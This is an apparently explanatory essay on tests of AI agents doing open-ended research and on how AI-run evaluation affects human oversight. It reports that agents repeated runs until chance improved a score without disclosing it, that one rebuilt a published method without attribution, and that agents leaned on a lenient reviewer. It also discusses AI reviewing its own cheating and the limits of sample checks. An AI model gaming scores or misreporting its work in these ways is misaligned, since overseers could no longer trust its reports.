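Most tests of AI agents' research ability give the agent a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead used "shadow evaluations", which gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had researchers who had written the paper grade the agent's answer. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

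Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each had six days and $3,000 for their own reasoning, plus computing power for experiments. One studied the personas that language models adopt. The other had to find how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect when its data has changed. The researchers gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every technical fault without help, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck. The original authors also recognised the agents' first hypotheses as similar to their own. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their money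 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the answers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol led to similar problems. Companies have since released stronger models, so the result describes mid-2026, not a permanent limit.

A score does not guarantee a discovery either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a strong recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

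GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's improvement on a generous reading. Its technique slowed training considerably, and adjusting for this and for work outside the task lowered the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better number, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up.

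Newer models that were probably trained on the paper still did not match its results, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without attribution. This was a single task, but it suggests that a score steers well only when the agents can produce improvements to select. The Anthropic agents could try about 150 methods per fault on small models with familiar problems.

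A larger experiment shows where agents do best when people leave them more freedom. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes 936 agents that wrote 936 studies over 12 weeks for 35 laboratories. People set the topics and budgets, and the agents did the research and reviewed one another's work. Two AI judges then compared 202 of the studies with similar human papers, without knowing which were which. The Russian account, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives these average scores out of 10:

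| Quality | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents did much better on the qualities a reviewer can check by running code, and slightly worse on the others. They often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests. The judges were also AI systems, so their judgments of novelty and significance are weaker evidence than rerunning an experiment.

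### Choosing what deserves a score

The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu separates two problems in setting the direction of research. One is judging whether a proposed direction is good. A laboratory could roughly score this by trying 20 directions and recording which led to better models. The other is deciding what deserves evaluation, which comes earlier, as it does in mathematics.

The company's loop could go wrong in this way even if every premise of the steering argument appears to hold. Suppose half of its 200 bugs come from one badly designed billing module. Replacing the module would prevent most future bugs, but a replacement fails many old tests at first, so the loop rejects it. After thirty rounds, the agent repairs 180 bugs, but the company still has the module it should have replaced.

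The tests are accurate and nobody has cheated. The company wanted fewer bugs, so it scored repairs, which was a reasonable choice when it began. It could add the number of new bugs per month to the score, but only after someone questioned the original goal.

The two agents in the shadow evaluations got stuck in a similar way. Kirgis and colleagues found that both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised their research design, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". The revisions made its claims easier to defend, but it kept the same research question.

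Agents can sometimes notice that a score is flawed. The agent that searched for better training data also challenged Hugging Face's earlier findings and identified faults in the benchmarks. But it could not change the evaluation, so it was up to people to act on what it had discovered.

### When AI also rates the progress

In the Anthropic study, people chose the benchmarks, but Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved their code and reviewed the suspected cases of cheating. If the model failed to recognize some kind of cheating, it could propose methods that cheated in that way and then miss the problem when reviewing them.

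AI ratings can also affect how people see the whole process. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses ratings from Anthropic's own models to estimate how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. A rise in such an index could mean that Claude leads more of the work, or that a newer model classifies the same work differently. Having the newer model rate the old work again would separate these explanations. The Red Queen search solved a similar problem by deleting a judge's scores when that judge was replaced.

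Control also depends on who chooses among evaluators. The agents in the shadow evaluations could use several AI reviewing tools, which gave conflicting reviews. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The other tools' reviews and the agents' own were much more critical and closer to the human verdict.

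People can keep some control by checking a random sample themselves. If 5% of an AI researcher's methods share a serious fault, checking 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. If only one method in a thousand has the fault, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance of finding it, nearly twice the number of methods in the Anthropic study.

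These figures assume that the person checking would recognise the fault. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on changing data, had worked on the same question. He saw that the agent had tried a few signals and then concluded that no useful signal existed, which he called "a huge leap". A company that lets AI choose its research questions will have fewer people who have worked on those questions themselves.
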